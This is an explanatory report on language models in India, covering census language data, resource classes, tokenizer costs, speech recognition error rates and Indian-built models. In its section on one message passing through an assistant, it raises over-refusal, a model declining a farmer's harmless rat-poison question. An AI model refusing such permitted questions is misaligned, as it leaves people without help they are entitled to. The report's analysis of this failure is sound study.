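# Multilingual language models in India and the shortage of safety and interpretability tools outside English

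## Languages, resources and the parts of a language model system

A large language model is a program that has learned from a vast body of text to predict what comes next, which lets it answer questions, translate and hold a conversation. People in India use these models through chat and voice assistants in Hindi, Tamil, Bengali and other languages. Researchers and companies have built tools to keep the models safe: tests of how a model behaves, filters that stop harmful messages, and methods for examining what goes on inside it. They built and checked most of these tools in English. How much that matters depends on which languages people in India speak and write, how much data exists for each one, and what an assistant does with a message before it replies.

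### India's languages in the census

India's newest official language figures are from its most recent census, in 2011. The next census is scheduled for February 2027 in most of the country (Business Standard, *Caste count returns to Census after 1931 as Centre notifies 40 questions*, 2026). Enumerators will again ask for each person's mother tongue and other languages (Outlook India, *Caste To Covid Vaccines*, 2026).

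In 2011 they wrote down whatever name people gave for the language their mother spoke to them in childhood, with instructions not to argue about whether it was a dialect. That produced 19,569 names. *Language* (2018), by the Office of the Registrar General, India, the government office that runs the census, describes how its staff reduced them to 1,369 mother tongues and then to 121 languages with at least 10,000 speakers each. The Constitution lists 22 of the 121 in its Eighth Schedule, hence the name "scheduled languages", and 96.71% of the population has one of these as a mother tongue. The twelve largest, with the script people usually write them in, are:

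| Language | Mother-tongue speakers, 2011 (millions) | Share of population | Usual script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 528.3 | 43.63% | Devanagari |
| Bengali | 97.2 | 8.03% | Bengali |
| Marathi | 83.0 | 6.86% | Devanagari |
| Telugu | 81.1 | 6.70% | Telugu |
| Tamil | 69.0 | 5.70% | Tamil |
| Gujarati | 55.5 | 4.58% | Gujarati |
| Urdu | 50.8 | 4.19% | Perso-Arabic |
| Kannada | 43.7 | 3.61% | Kannada |
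| Odia | 37.5 | 3.10% | Odia |
| Malayalam | 34.8 | 2.88% | Malayalam |
| Punjabi | 33.1 | 2.74% | Gurmukhi |
| Assamese | 15.3 | 1.26% | Bengali-Assamese |

The other ten range from Maithili, with 13.6 million speakers, to Sanskrit, with 24,821. The list includes Bodo, which has 1.5 million speakers, but not Bhili, which has 10.4 million. An assistant that handled all 22 scheduled languages would cover the mother tongues of nearly everyone in India, but those of only about an eighth of people in the north-eastern state of Nagaland.

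The census total of 528 million Hindi speakers includes only 322 million people who gave "Hindi" as their mother tongue. The other 206 million gave a name that census staff group under Hindi, such as Bhojpuri (50.6 million), Chhattisgarhi (16.2 million) or Magahi (12.7 million). The census also counted Maithili under Hindi until it became a scheduled language, and has listed it separately since 2001. A company that says its product "supports Hindi" can therefore cite 528 million people, though two in five of them named something other than Hindi as their mother tongue. Many of them presumably know standard Hindi as well.

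These languages also belong to different families. About 78% of Indians speak Indo-European languages such as Hindi and Bengali, and nearly 20% speak Dravidian languages such as Tamil and Telugu, according to the People's Archive of Rural India's summary of the *Language Atlas of India, 2011*. Most of the rest speak Austro-Asiatic languages such as Santali or Tibeto-Burmese languages such as Manipuri.

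English is the most widely known language in India after Hindi. About 129 million people, or 10.6% of the population, speak it as a first, second or third language. In 2011, 259,678 people named it as their mother tongue. More than 99% of its speakers learned it as a second or third language, according to *The India We Miss* in the magazine Open.

Other estimates disagree with the census in both directions. *Indianisation of English as a Language* (Vishal, 2025) cites a 2019 survey in which about 6% claimed any English, but also reports that 72% of men and 83% of women say they have none, which would leave a little over a fifth of adults with some. All of these figures are self-reported and probably depend on how the question is worded. Even by the highest estimate, more than three quarters of the country has no English.

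### Code-mixing and romanised text

Everyday messages often mix languages or use another language's script, which census categories don't account for. In the invented but ordinary message *Chuhe marne wali dawa kitni mix karni hai?* ("How much rat poison do I have to mix?"), the grammar and nearly all the words are Hindi, *mix* is English, and all the letters are Latin.

Code-mixing is using two languages in one message, as with *mix* here. Romanised text is written in Latin letters although the language normally uses another script. Either can occur without the other. The same person could type the whole sentence in Devanagari, including *mix*, or write pure Hindi in Latin letters.

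Romanised Hindi has no standard spelling, which can cause safety tools to misread it. Careful writers use *maarne* for "to kill" and *marne* for "to die", but many people type *marne* for both. *Dawa* on its own means "medicine". A filter that matches single words could therefore find "die" and "medicine" in a question about killing rats. Devanagari spells the two verbs differently, so the filter could tell them apart, but it would still match *dawa* as "medicine".

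### What "low-resource" means

A low-resource language is one with little digital text, labelled data or software for training and testing models, however many people speak it. Labelled data are examples that someone has marked with the right answer, such as messages tagged "harmful" or "harmless".

A low-resource language is easy to confuse with one that has few speakers or is endangered. A language with few speakers may have plenty of data, and a language is endangered when its speakers stop passing it on to their children, whether or not it has a large Wikipedia. *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020) opens by comparing two national languages with 29 million and 18 million native speakers. One has about 2 million Wikipedia articles and 69 items in two large catalogues of language data, while the other has 5,500 articles and 2 items.

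From measures of this kind they built the scale that most later work uses. For each language they counted labelled datasets in the same two catalogues, LDC and ELRA, and took the number of Wikipedia pages as a measure of unlabelled text. The languages fell into six classes:

| Class | Data available | Languages | Speakers | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Almost none of either kind | 2,191 | 1.0 billion | Warlpiri, Dahalo |
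| 1 | Some text, almost no labelled data | 222 | 1.0 billion | Bhojpuri, Cherokee |
| 2 | A small set of labelled data | 19 | 300 million | Konkani, Zulu |
| 3 | Much text, too little labelled data | 28 | 1.1 billion | Bengali, Indonesian |
| 4 | Text on a par with class 5, less labelled data | 18 | 1.6 billion | Russian, Korean |
| 5 | Plenty of both | 7 | 2.5 billion | English, Spanish |

Census speaker numbers are a poor predictor of an Indian language's class. Bhojpuri has about 22 times as many speakers in India as Konkani but is one class lower, perhaps partly because Konkani is a scheduled language and Bhojpuri is not. Bengali has 97 million speakers in India alone but is only in class 3.

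Outside India, too, a language with more speakers is not always in a higher resource class. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, lists speaker numbers, class and endangerment for seven languages. Yoruba, spoken mainly in Nigeria, has 47 million speakers and is in class 2, while Belarusian has 5.1 million and is in class 3, although UNESCO rates it as vulnerable. Tajik has about eight times as many speakers as Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia, and both are in class 1.

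The scale is rough, partly by design. Joshi and colleagues counted datasets and ignored their size because tasks need very different amounts of data. A translation system needs millions of sentence pairs, while a question-answering system could do well with about 100,000 examples. The researchers also left out some large collections, such as the dictionary database PanLex. The counts date from 2020, so languages that have gained data since then may belong in a higher class.

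A deeper objection is that no single scale could do the job. Nigatu and colleagues (2024), in *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages*, read 150 papers from 2017 to 2023 that study "low-resource" languages and asked what each one meant by the word. Lack of labelled data was the most common criterion for the twenty languages that came up most, at 39.8%, but the papers also pointed to missing software, missing experts, missing devices and missing money. Nigatu and colleagues sort the answers into four kinds:

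- social and political conditions, such as whether schools, government and the media use the language
- people and access: native speakers, linguists, researchers, and devices to get online with
- things that someone has to make, such as grammars, datasets and software
- the say that speakers have over what anyone builds for them

Languages in the same class can differ on all of these. Cherokee and Kalaallisut, the official language of Greenland, are both in class 1. Cherokee has around 2,000 speakers and is endangered, yet it has better digital support than Kalaallisut, which has about 50,000 speakers and is not endangered. The last item on the list can shrink a dataset even where recordings exist. In one project for Kanien'kéha, an Indigenous language of North America, researchers recorded 24 hours of speech, but only 3.46 hours remained after community members told them it would be wrong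 to use the voices of people who had died.

I think the objection is right, but it doesn't make the classes useless. They give a fair first guess at how much text a model has seen in a language, though they are a poor guide to whether anyone has written a safety test in it or whether a company could find people to check one. For example, one paper in the survey describes Assamese as having a very old and rich literary history but language technology that is still at a very early stage.

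### One message through an assistant

If a farmer sends the rat-poison question to an assistant on a phone, the message passes through several pieces of software, each of which can introduce English.

**Input.** If the farmer speaks, a speech recogniser first turns the sound into text. Developers need recordings with matching transcripts to build one, and for many languages these are scarcer than text. The recogniser also has to pick a script and a spelling for *mix*. Some operators then translate the text into English before it reaches the model and translate the answer back, so every step in between uses the English text, including any mistranslations.

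**Tokenizer.** The text then goes to the tokenizer, which cuts it into tokens, the units a model reads and writes. A token can be a word, part of a word, or a single byte. Developers make a tokenizer by running a program that finds the most common letter sequences in sample text. If most of the sample is English, English words tend to stay whole while Hindi words break into fragments, so the same question takes more tokens and more computation in Hindi.

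**Model.** The language model takes the tokens and produces a reply, one token at a time. Most of its ability comes from pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text, much of it English, from the web and other sources. Joshi and colleagues worried in 2020 that methods of this kind would make the "poor poorer", since class 0 languages have practically no text to learn from. Training on a related language doesn't always make up for this. In a 2019 system that matched sentences across languages, the error rate from English was 7.8% for Arabic and 60.71% for Amharic, which belongs to the same family. That system is old, but its results are a reason not to assume that a model that works well in Hindi will also work well in Bhojpuri.

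After pretraining, developers use safety training to teach the model to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. English influences this stage through the example requests and the people who decide which answers are acceptable. What a model ought to refuse also varies with law and culture, as Ivanova points out. For the farmer, the more likely failure is over-refusal, where the model declines a harmless question because it mentions poison and killing.

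**Guard model.** Many services add a guard model, a separate classifier that labels the user's message, the reply, or both as safe or unsafe, and block whatever it labels unsafe. Guard models are trained on labelled examples of harm, the kind of data that languages in classes 1 to 3 lack. A guard model can therefore fail even when the main model interprets the question correctly. If its training data contained no romanised Hindi, its label for *marne wali dawa* is close to a guess.

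**Reply.** If nothing blocks the answer, the farmer gets it as text, or as speech from a voice synthesiser, which needs recordings of its own. A mistake at any earlier step may already have made the answer wrong. For example, if the speech recogniser transcribes the wrong poison's name, the farmer may get the correct dose for a different poison.

Developers and researchers also use judge models and machine translation outside this path, mostly before release. A judge model is a language model that grades another model's answers. Developers often use one because they test a model with thousands of requests, far too many for people to grade by hand. If the judge is weak in Tajik, its grades for Tajik answers will be poor too. The test requests themselves usually originate in English. PolyRefuse, a set of harmful and harmless requests in 14 languages, began as English collections that researchers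 machine-translated into the other 13.

Ivanova added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik in the same way. The free translation library did not offer Bashkir or Tajik, so the work required Google's cloud service. The manual check of the translations relied on fluent Russian and a background in Turkish and Persian, which are close relatives of the three languages, rather than on knowledge of the languages themselves. Many translated tests get less checking than this, but a native speaker would still catch problems it missed.

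Interpretability is the attempt to explain a model's behaviour from the numbers it computes internally. In one simple method, researchers record the model's activity on harmful and harmless requests, average each set, and subtract one average from the other. The difference is a direction in the model's internal space that they can strengthen or remove to see whether refusals change. Other methods break the activity into many small features and attach a short description to each. Researchers must choose the input text for both kinds of method, and a direction or feature they find using English text may not drive the model's behaviour in Hindi.

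## Access: token costs, answer quality and speech in Indian languages

Sarvam AI's *Saaras*, the guide to a speech recogniser from a company in Bengaluru, lists 22 Indian languages plus English. They are the 22 scheduled languages. When a company says that a product "supports 22 languages", it can mean any of the following:

- The product accepts the language and returns something in it.
- It answers in the language as well as it answers in English.
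- It does so at a price and speed that people can use.

A product can easily manage the first without the other two. Outsiders can check price and speed most easily, because both depend heavily on the tokenizer, which many companies publish.

### How a tokenizer learns its vocabulary

Most current tokenizers use a method called byte-pair encoding. A developer picks some sample text and a vocabulary size, and a program does the rest:

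1. It turns the sample into bytes, the small units in which computers store text. Under UTF-8, the usual standard, an English letter takes one byte and a Devanagari character takes three. The vocabulary starts as the 256 possible bytes.
2. It counts every pair of neighbouring tokens and joins the most common pair into a new token. In English text, *t* and *h* might become *th*.
3. It counts again with the new token included, so *th* and *e* can become *the*.
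4. It repeats this until the vocabulary is full, often at 100,000 tokens or more.

The finished tokenizer applies the same merges to any new text. *Dawa*, the Hindi word for "medicine" in the farmer's question about rat poison, is written दवा in Devanagari, with three characters of three bytes each. The tokenizer needs several merges to rebuild the characters and more to join them into a word. Each merge must be common enough in the sample to be included, and few of them will be if the sample is mostly English. A tokenizer with no Devanagari merges would use nine tokens for दवा. The English word *medicine* has eight bytes but appears so often in English text that it is probably a single token.

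Shravan (2026), in *BrahmicTokenizer-131K*, reports that the tokenizer of Mistral-Nemo, a model from the French company Mistral, has 131,072 tokens, none of them in the Odia script. That tokenizer needs 99 tokens for a 37-character sentence meaning "Odia is the official language of Odisha state". Shravan's tokenizer, which has a vocabulary of the same size, needs 21. Sarvam-M, an Indian model built on one of Mistral's, uses the same tokenizer as Mistral-Nemo and so has the same problem.

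### Fertility and what it costs

Fertility is the average number of tokens a tokenizer needs for one word of a language. A 300-word message takes 390 tokens at 1.3 tokens per word, a typical figure for English, and 1,200 at 4 tokens per word. Higher fertility also means fewer words fit in the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can work with at once. A window of 128,000 tokens holds about 98,000 words at the lower fertility and 32,000 at the higher one. A model writes one token at a time, so a 300-word reply would also take about three times as long at the higher fertility.

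Shravan measured fertility on FLORES-200, a set of 2,009 sentences professionally translated into many languages. The last column is the mean over 11 Indian languages.

| Tokenizer | Vocabulary | English | Hindi | Bengali | Tamil | Malayalam | Odia | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam-30B | 262,000 | 1.24 | 1.39 | 1.68 | 2.36 | 2.94 | 1.97 | 2.14 |
| Sarvam-1 | 68,000 | 1.43 | 1.40 | 2.05 | 2.16 | 2.83 | 2.33 | 2.30 |
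| Gemma 3 (Google) | 262,000 | 1.24 | 1.39 | 1.68 | 2.36 | 3.33 | 4.83 | 2.70 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (OpenAI) | 200,000 | 1.22 | 1.64 | 2.33 | 3.15 | 3.50 | 6.79 | 3.10 |
| Mistral-Nemo, Sarvam-M | 131,000 | 1.27 | 1.94 | 2.92 | 3.59 | 4.74 | 18.18 | 4.87 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 129,000 | 1.23 | 2.95 | 2.79 | 4.92 | 7.94 | 7.61 | 5.10 |
| Qwen3-8B (Alibaba) | 152,000 | 1.26 | 4.75 | 7.10 | 10.00 | 13.29 | 13.60 | 9.36 |
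| Llama-3.1-8B (Meta) | 128,000 | 1.24 | 2.67 | 7.99 | 12.28 | 16.16 | 16.78 | 10.43 |

These counts help check companies' claims. DQIndia's *Sarvam AI launches audio model for 22 Indian languages* (2026) reports that the tokenizer in one of Sarvam's models uses 1.4 to 2.1 tokens per word. Shravan's figures for Sarvam-1 are within that range for five of the 11 languages, including Hindi and Bengali, but reach 2.83 for Malayalam and 4.75 for Assamese.

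Fertility has a weakness as a measure of cost, which is that words carry different amounts of meaning in different languages. Malayalam packs into one word what English spreads over several, so its high number of tokens per word looks worse than it is. A fairer comparison takes the same sentences in both languages and divides one token count by the other. Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026), in *The Indic Token Tax in 2026*, did this for 25 combinations of language and script. A value of 2 means twice the tokens of English for the same content:

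| Language | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Sarvam-1 | Sarvam-30B and 105B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 4.78 | 1.57 | 2.81 | 1.14 | 1.31 |
| Bengali | 5.90 | 1.72 | 2.03 | 1.11 | 1.21 |
| Marathi | 5.04 | 1.82 | 3.00 | 1.07 | 1.39 |
| Malayalam | 8.94 | 1.95 | 4.41 | 1.35 | 1.62 |
| Tamil | 7.63 | 1.98 | 3.07 | 1.16 | 1.47 |
| Urdu | 4.36 | 1.66 | 2.37 | 7.41 | 1.53 |
| Punjabi | 7.92 | 2.62 | 4.48 | 1.25 | 1.54 |
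| Odia | 12.48 | 5.01 | 5.58 | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| Santali (Ol Chiki script) | 12.76 | 13.72 | 6.44 | 11.78 | 1.81 |

Newer models still use some of these tokenizers. OpenAI's software library assigns GPT-5 the same tokenizer as GPT-4o, and DeepSeek's V4 models split plain text exactly as V3 did. Anthropic and Google publish no tokenizer for Claude or Gemini, so neither model is in the comparison. Both Shravan and Arimbur's team have their own tokenizers to promote, but anyone can repeat their counts from the public files.

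Newer vocabularies have closed most of the gap with English for the large languages. Hindi took 378% more tokens than English on GPT-4's tokenizer and takes 57% more on GPT-4o's. The gap has narrowed much less for Odia and has widened slightly for Santali. A bigger vocabulary may not help a language that hardly appears in the text sample used to build it, because the extra entries go to common sequences of characters. Shravan attributes Sarvam-30B's better Odia figure to its developers adding extra text in Indian scripts to the sample.

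Developers can also add tokens to an existing vocabulary. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports that doing so cut mean fertility across eight Indian languages from 3.55 to 2.18. The model's developers also tried a larger extension, which lowered fertility further, but they dropped it because it made one language worse and would have needed a second embedding matrix, the table that stores a row of numbers for each token.

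Sarvam-1 illustrates the trade-offs of a small vocabulary. Nearly three quarters of the tokens in its vocabulary contain Indian scripts, and it needs close to as few tokens for Marathi and Bengali as for English. But it needs 7.41 times as many for Urdu, which uses a Perso-Arabic script, and 17% more tokens than GPT-4o for English.

### Romanised text

The token cost of Hindi also depends on the script. GPT-4's tokenizer used nearly five times as many tokens for Hindi in Devanagari as for English, but only 1.36 times as many for romanised Hindi mixed with English. The two figures are not strictly comparable because the second comes from informal social media posts with human English translations. Arimbur and colleagues also counted tokens for the same Wikipedia text in both scripts, and GPT-4's tokenizer used 60% fewer for the romanised version.

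The saving from romanising Hindi disappears on tokenizers built for Indian languages. Romanised Hindi takes 23% more tokens than Devanagari on Sarvam-30B and 76% more on Sarvam-1. Presumably their developers gave Indian scripts many long tokens but had little romanised text in the sample. A service tuned to use few tokens for Devanagari could therefore be less efficient for the many people who type in Latin letters. Mizo, a language of north-eastern India, is normally written in Latin letters but still needs about twice as many tokens as English on every tokenizer in the comparison.

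### When low fertility is a bad sign

A tokenizer can achieve low fertility (few tokens per word) by discarding text. *Efficiency Measured in English* (2026) found that mBERT, an older multilingual model, needs only 1.10 tokens per Odia word, fewer than it needs for text in Latin script. However, 87.9% of those tokens are the same "unknown" marker, which replaces almost every Odia word, and nothing later in the system can recover the original. Splitting text into bytes uses more tokens but keeps the information.

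To check whether tokenizers lose characters, *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (2026) turns the tokens back into text and counts the characters that are missing. A buyer who compares tokenizers for an Indian language should run the same check before trusting a low token count.

### From tokens to rupees

AI companies usually charge developers per token, so the extra tokens raise developers' bills. Arimbur and colleagues priced a hypothetical customer-support bot that handles 100,000 chats a month, each with 800 tokens of input and 400 of output in English. On GPT-4o, the bot would cost ₹56,640 a month in English, ₹89,145 in Hindi and ₹283,601 in Odia. The calculation assumes that support chats have the same token ratios as Wikipedia-style sentences. It also leaves out any fixed English instructions, and including them would shrink the gap.

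The choice of model affects cost more than the choice of language. On Sarvam's 105B model, the same bot would cost about ₹3,600 in English and ₹5,100 in Odia, both less than a tenth of what GPT-4o costs in English. These figures are based on a price of ₹60 per million output tokens. Kanchwala, in *India's Sarvam AI Launches Upgraded 105B Model*, gives ₹25 for the updated version. At these prices, the tokenizer is no longer much of an obstacle for developers who can choose their model, but it still matters for those who need GPT-4o, perhaps for its better answers.

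### Does the model answer as well as in English?

To compare a model's answers in Odia and English, researchers need the same questions in both languages, hard enough that models don't all score near the top. Well-known tests tend either to be too easy or to lack matching questions in the two languages.

Multilingual MMLU, or MMMLU, is a translated set of multiple-choice exam questions. OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) calls it saturated, with the top models clustered at high scores. A translated exam also leaves out much of what an Indian user might ask about, such as local law, food or literature.

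OpenAI built IndQA to fill that gap. It has 2,278 questions on ten areas of Indian culture and everyday life, written by 261 experts with native-level fluency who worked directly in each language instead of translating from English. It covers English, Hinglish (the everyday mix of Hindi and English) and ten other languages: Bengali, Gujarati, Hindi, Kannada, Malayalam, Marathi, Odia, Punjabi, Tamil and Telugu. It leaves out 12 scheduled languages, including Urdu, Assamese and Maithili.

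Experts also wrote criteria for each question and gave each one a point value. A reply that met criteria worth 5 and 3 points but missed one worth 2 would score 80%. A judge model, which may itself be weak in Odia or Punjabi, decides which criteria a reply meets. OpenAI supplies an English translation of each question so others can check the material.

IndQA's scores are easy to misread for two reasons that OpenAI gives. First, the questions differ between languages, so a model may score higher in Tamil than in Odia because the Tamil questions were easier. Second, OpenAI kept only questions that most of its strongest models failed at the time the experts wrote them. A low score therefore doesn't mean that a model fails most everyday questions in Hindi, and OpenAI's models may look worse than competitors that weren't used to select the questions. OpenAI recommends using the test to track one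 family of models over time. By that measure, it reports significant improvement, with substantial room for more.

*IndicDBBench* (2026) uses the same questions across English, five Indian languages and Hinglish to test the narrow task of turning a question into a database query. Accuracy was lower than in English, and within every model it fell further in the languages that needed more tokens. On average, Telugu took 6 times as many tokens as English, while Hinglish took 1.35 times as many.

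Fragmented text may make models answer worse, but the evidence is weak. The correlation between extra tokens and lost accuracy was 0.70 across the six language variants, but with so few of them this could be chance (p ≈ 0.12), and it drops to 0.47 without Hinglish. The languages that split into the most tokens also tend to have the least training text, which would lower accuracy by itself. *IndicDBBench* treats token count as one contributing factor, which seems right. A better tokenizer would make Telugu cheaper to use, but it is much less certain to make the answers as good as those in English.

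### Speech and how to count its errors

Many people speak a language they rarely or never type. Someone who grew up speaking Bhojpuri may have learned to read and write only in standard Hindi, and someone with little schooling may not type at all. Voice is then the only practical way to use an assistant. Pulikodan, Basu and colleagues (2026) write in *SraVaani 1.0* that government services, health care and education increasingly rely on speech, which shuts out people whose language the software doesn't recognise.

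The usual measure of a speech recogniser is its word error rate. Researchers compare its transcript with one that a person has checked, count the words it got wrong, left out or added, and divide by the number of words in the correct version. The farmer's question, *Chuhe marne wali dawa kitni mix karni hai?*, has eight words, so one mistake gives an error rate of 12.5%. The rate can go above 100% if the recogniser adds many words.

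Word error rate is too harsh for Indian languages, because many words have more than one acceptable spelling. If the reference transcript has *mix* in Latin letters and the recogniser writes it in Devanagari, this counts as an error even though the recogniser identified the word correctly. *Towards Orthographically-Informed Evaluation of Speech Recognition Systems for Indian Languages* (Bhogale, Javed and colleagues, 2026) accepts any valid spelling instead. This lowered measured error rates by 6.3 percentage points on average and brought them closer to how people judged the transcripts. Both methods still count all words equally, so a mistake in the name of a poison counts the same as a mistake in *hai* ("is").

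### Speech recognition in independent tests

The largest recent test uses the spelling-aware method. For Bhogale, Dhir and colleagues (2026), in *Voice of India*, more than 36,000 people recorded unscripted two-person conversations, many of them on cheap phones with poor connections. The researchers ran 14 speech recognition systems on 536 hours of this speech in 15 languages. Some of the word error rates, in percent, were:

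| Language | Sarvam Audio | Gemini 3 Pro | IndicConformer | GPT-4o Transcribe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 5.0 | 6.0 | 8.2 | 33.9 |
| Bengali | 6.1 | 8.5 | 10.7 | 44.9 |
| Urdu | 7.0 | 9.1 | 8.1 | 35.4 |
| Marathi | 9.4 | 10.7 | 13.1 | 55.6 |
| Odia | 14.0 | 20.9 | 14.4 | 72.5 |
| Tamil | 14.2 | 15.7 | 19.9 | 64.2 |
| Malayalam | 18.9 | 21.7 | 26.0 | 97.0 |
| Chhattisgarhi | 17.6 | 17.2 | 31.6 | 45.2 |
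| Bhojpuri | 20.9 | 18.4 | 35.4 | 49.0 |
| Maithili | 24.8 | 25.6 | 24.7 | 60.4 |

The best systems get about one word in 20 wrong in Hindi and one in four in Maithili. At the Maithili rate, a question as long as the farmer's would contain two errors on average. Bhogale and colleagues treat a 20% error rate as a rough limit for practical use, and no system stays below it in every language. The census groups Bhojpuri and Chhattisgarhi under Hindi, but the lowest error rates for them are about three to four times the lowest rate for Hindi.

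Error rates also varied by district, from an average of about 4% in Nainital, in the Himalayan foothills, to 44% in Mannarakkat in Kerala. Rates for Chhattisgarhi speakers who had moved to Tamil Nadu were 55% to 65%. Gemini 3 Pro's error rate was about ten percentage points higher on the noisiest quarter of the recordings than on the clearest quarter. Differences by age, sex and income were small by comparison.

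The test may give an advantage to IndicConformer, an open model from AI4Bharat, the research group at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras to which some of the authors belong. For Assamese, Odia, Urdu and Maithili, the reference transcripts began as IndicConformer's own output, which people then corrected. IndicConformer came first or second in those four languages and lower in the other 11. Several rounds of human checking should have removed most errors, but some patterns from the model's output could remain in the transcripts.

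*Voice of India* covers 13 of the 22 scheduled languages. *SraVaani 1.0*, from the Indian Institute of Science, covers more of them and compares the institute's own speech recogniser with Gemini 3 Flash, IndicConformer and Saaras V3 by word error rate. In Hindi, all four had error rates of around 14%, within a percentage point of each other. The rates ranged from 57% to 72% in Santali, from 54% to 81% in Konkani, and from 38% to 103% in Manipuri. The systems' developers list all three languages as supported. The Santali test has only seven minutes of audio, so its exact figures are unreliable, but error rates above 50% are hard to explain by chance alone.

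The same study tested 32 languages and dialects that only its own system officially supports. That system had an average error rate of 50%, against 68% for Gemini 3 Flash and 74% for Saaras V3. These figures probably overstate its lead, because it was trained on recordings from the same collection as the test, as Pulikodan and colleagues acknowledge. In Nyishi, a language of Arunachal Pradesh, every system that produced any output got more than 90% of words wrong.

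Error rates from different tests are not directly comparable. Gemini 3 Flash had an error rate for Bhojpuri of 22.6% in *Voice of India* and 45.0% in *SraVaani 1.0*. The speakers in *Voice of India* were chatting by phone, while those in *SraVaani 1.0* were describing pictures, and only *Voice of India* accepted alternative spellings.

### What Sarvam reports for Saaras V4

Sarvam added Saaras V4, its newest speech recogniser, to its developer service in July 2026 (Sarvam AI, 2026) and later made it the default. The independent results above are for earlier Sarvam models, and the figures for V4 are the company's own.

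Business Standard's *Sarvam AI Saaras V4* (2026) reports that the system picks the wrong language 5.22% of the time across 22 languages, which can put the whole transcript in the wrong script. This language identification error rate is easily mistaken for a word error rate. For the ten most widely spoken languages, it is 2.9%. If each language counted equally, the other 12 would average about 7%, or roughly one recording in 14.

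Sarvam claims the best transcription performance on all 22 languages, but its test on the public Vistaar benchmark covers only ten. NDTV Profit's *Sarvam AI Unveils Saaras V4 Speech Model With Multilingual, Multi-Source Audio Capabilities* reports a word error rate of 16.03%, from a test in which the recogniser received keywords to listen for. Developers can also supply up to 50 names or technical terms if they know the likely vocabulary, which they don't in an open conversation. Sarvam AI's *Introducing Saaras V3* reported 19.31% for the previous version on ten languages, but that test used different recordings and no keywords, so the difference between the two rates doesn't measure the improvement between versions.

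V4 can return the same speech in its native script, in Latin letters, in a mix of scripts, or as an English translation. The developer's choice affects every later step. For example, Latin letters would raise the token count on Sarvam's own language model.

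## Models and services deployed in India

By late 2026, a developer building an assistant in Marathi or Odia could use a language model trained by Indian developers, rent a foreign model over the internet, or download a foreign model and adapt it. The makers of these models publish long lists of supported languages but much less information about how safely the models behave in each one.

### Sarvam's 30B and 105B models

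Sarvam AI, the Bengaluru company behind the Saaras speech recogniser, launched two language models at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi on 18 February 2026, according to Padmanabhan (2026), in *Sarvam AI launches 30B and 105B open-source models*. Sarvam 30B and Sarvam 105B are named for how many billions of parameters they have. Parameters are the numbers a developer adjusts during training. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token and so need less computation than their size suggests. The 105B model uses about 10.3 billion parameters per token.

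By March Sarvam had also released the weights, the files that contain the parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the models. Sarvam used the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets people modify the models and sell services built on them (Open Source For You, *Sarvam Releases 30B And 105B LLMs Under Apache 2.0*, 2026).

Sarvam AI's pages differ on how many languages its 105B model supports. On the model's download page, *Sarvam-105B*, the company claims the best performance for the model's size across 22 Indian languages. The developer documentation, also titled *Sarvam-105B*, lists only the ten most-spoken Indian languages plus English, in native script, Latin letters or a mix. The shorter list is consistent with the company's report in *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* that it gave a substantial part of the training budget to those ten languages. The documentation omits Santali,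 for example, although the model's tokenizer handles the Santali script well.

The claim about 22 languages comes from a test that Sarvam built. Sarvam translated 110 English prompts, 50 of them general chat and 60 on science, mathematics and coding, into all the scheduled languages in both native and Latin script, for a total of 4,840 prompts. Google's Gemini 3 then compared pairs of answers, using English reference answers from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 to help judge usefulness. Sarvam 105B won 90% of the comparisons on average, and Sarvam 30B won 89%.

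A margin that wide probably reflects a real advantage in writing Indian languages. But the prompts were first written in English, another language model judged the answers, and an average over 22 languages can hide a bad result in Bodo or Dogri. Sarvam has published the prompts, so others can repeat the test. One reason to do so is that the company reports two different scores for the 30B model on the same mathematics test, 80.0 in a table and 88.3 in the text, and 88.3 is the 105B model's score.

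*Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026) reports independent results from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. On the company's index of general ability, which isn't a test of Indian languages, the 105B model scored 18 and the 30B model 12. Sarvam's earlier model, Sarvam-M, scored 8.

For safety training, Sarvam wrote a dataset covering what it calls standard and India-specific risks. It added trick requests found by an automated search for weaknesses and paired them with acceptable answers. It followed an internal rulebook inspired by the "constitutions" that leading AI companies have published. Sarvam's description of the dataset doesn't give a breakdown by language. Its benchmark tables cover mathematics, coding, knowledge and web tasks but not refusals, and its Indian-language test scores fluency, correct language and script, usefulness and length. None of this shows whether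 the safety training works in Tamil, for example. The only known limitation listed in the developer documentation is that the model's reasoning can use up the token allowance for its answer.

On 22 November Sarvam released Sarvam-105B-1711, a new set of weights for the larger model. Kanchwala reports that in a user's comparison it averaged 73.9 on eight tests, against 74.0 for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and that nobody has independently checked the figures. Sarvam's service now runs on these weights, but the documentation still lists the original model's scores, including the 90% win rate, probably because Sarvam hasn't updated the page.

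A compressed version of the new model fits on a single graphics card with 96 GB of memory, so a hospital or state agency could run it in its own building. For patient records, that matters more than a gain of one or two points on a benchmark.

Sarvam is also planning a model with about a trillion parameters. Its co-founder Pratyush Kumar puts the cost at $150–200 million in Mint's *Sarvam’s trillion-parameter model to cost $150-200 million, says co-founder Pratyush Kumar* (2026). In October he said the model would be released in February. The company was still setting up the computers then and expected training to take three to four months after that, which left little time for delays.

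### BharatGen's Param2

BharatGen is a government-funded non-profit consortium led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay. In *Building AI models from ground up makes you competitive*, Chatterjee puts its funding from the IT ministry at over ₹900 crore (₹9 billion). Its main language model, Param2, has 17 billion parameters and uses 2.4 billion for each token. BharatGen's *Param-2-17B* lists the model's languages as English and all 22 of India's scheduled languages.

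The same document breaks down the text that BharatGen trained the model on. Of about 22 trillion tokens, 11 trillion (half) are English and 3.5 trillion (about 16%) are in categories set aside for Indian languages, including Hindi. Most of the rest is computer code and mathematics. BharatGen is a consortium whose purpose is to serve Indian languages, but it used about three times as much English text, probably because there wasn't enough text in Indian languages.

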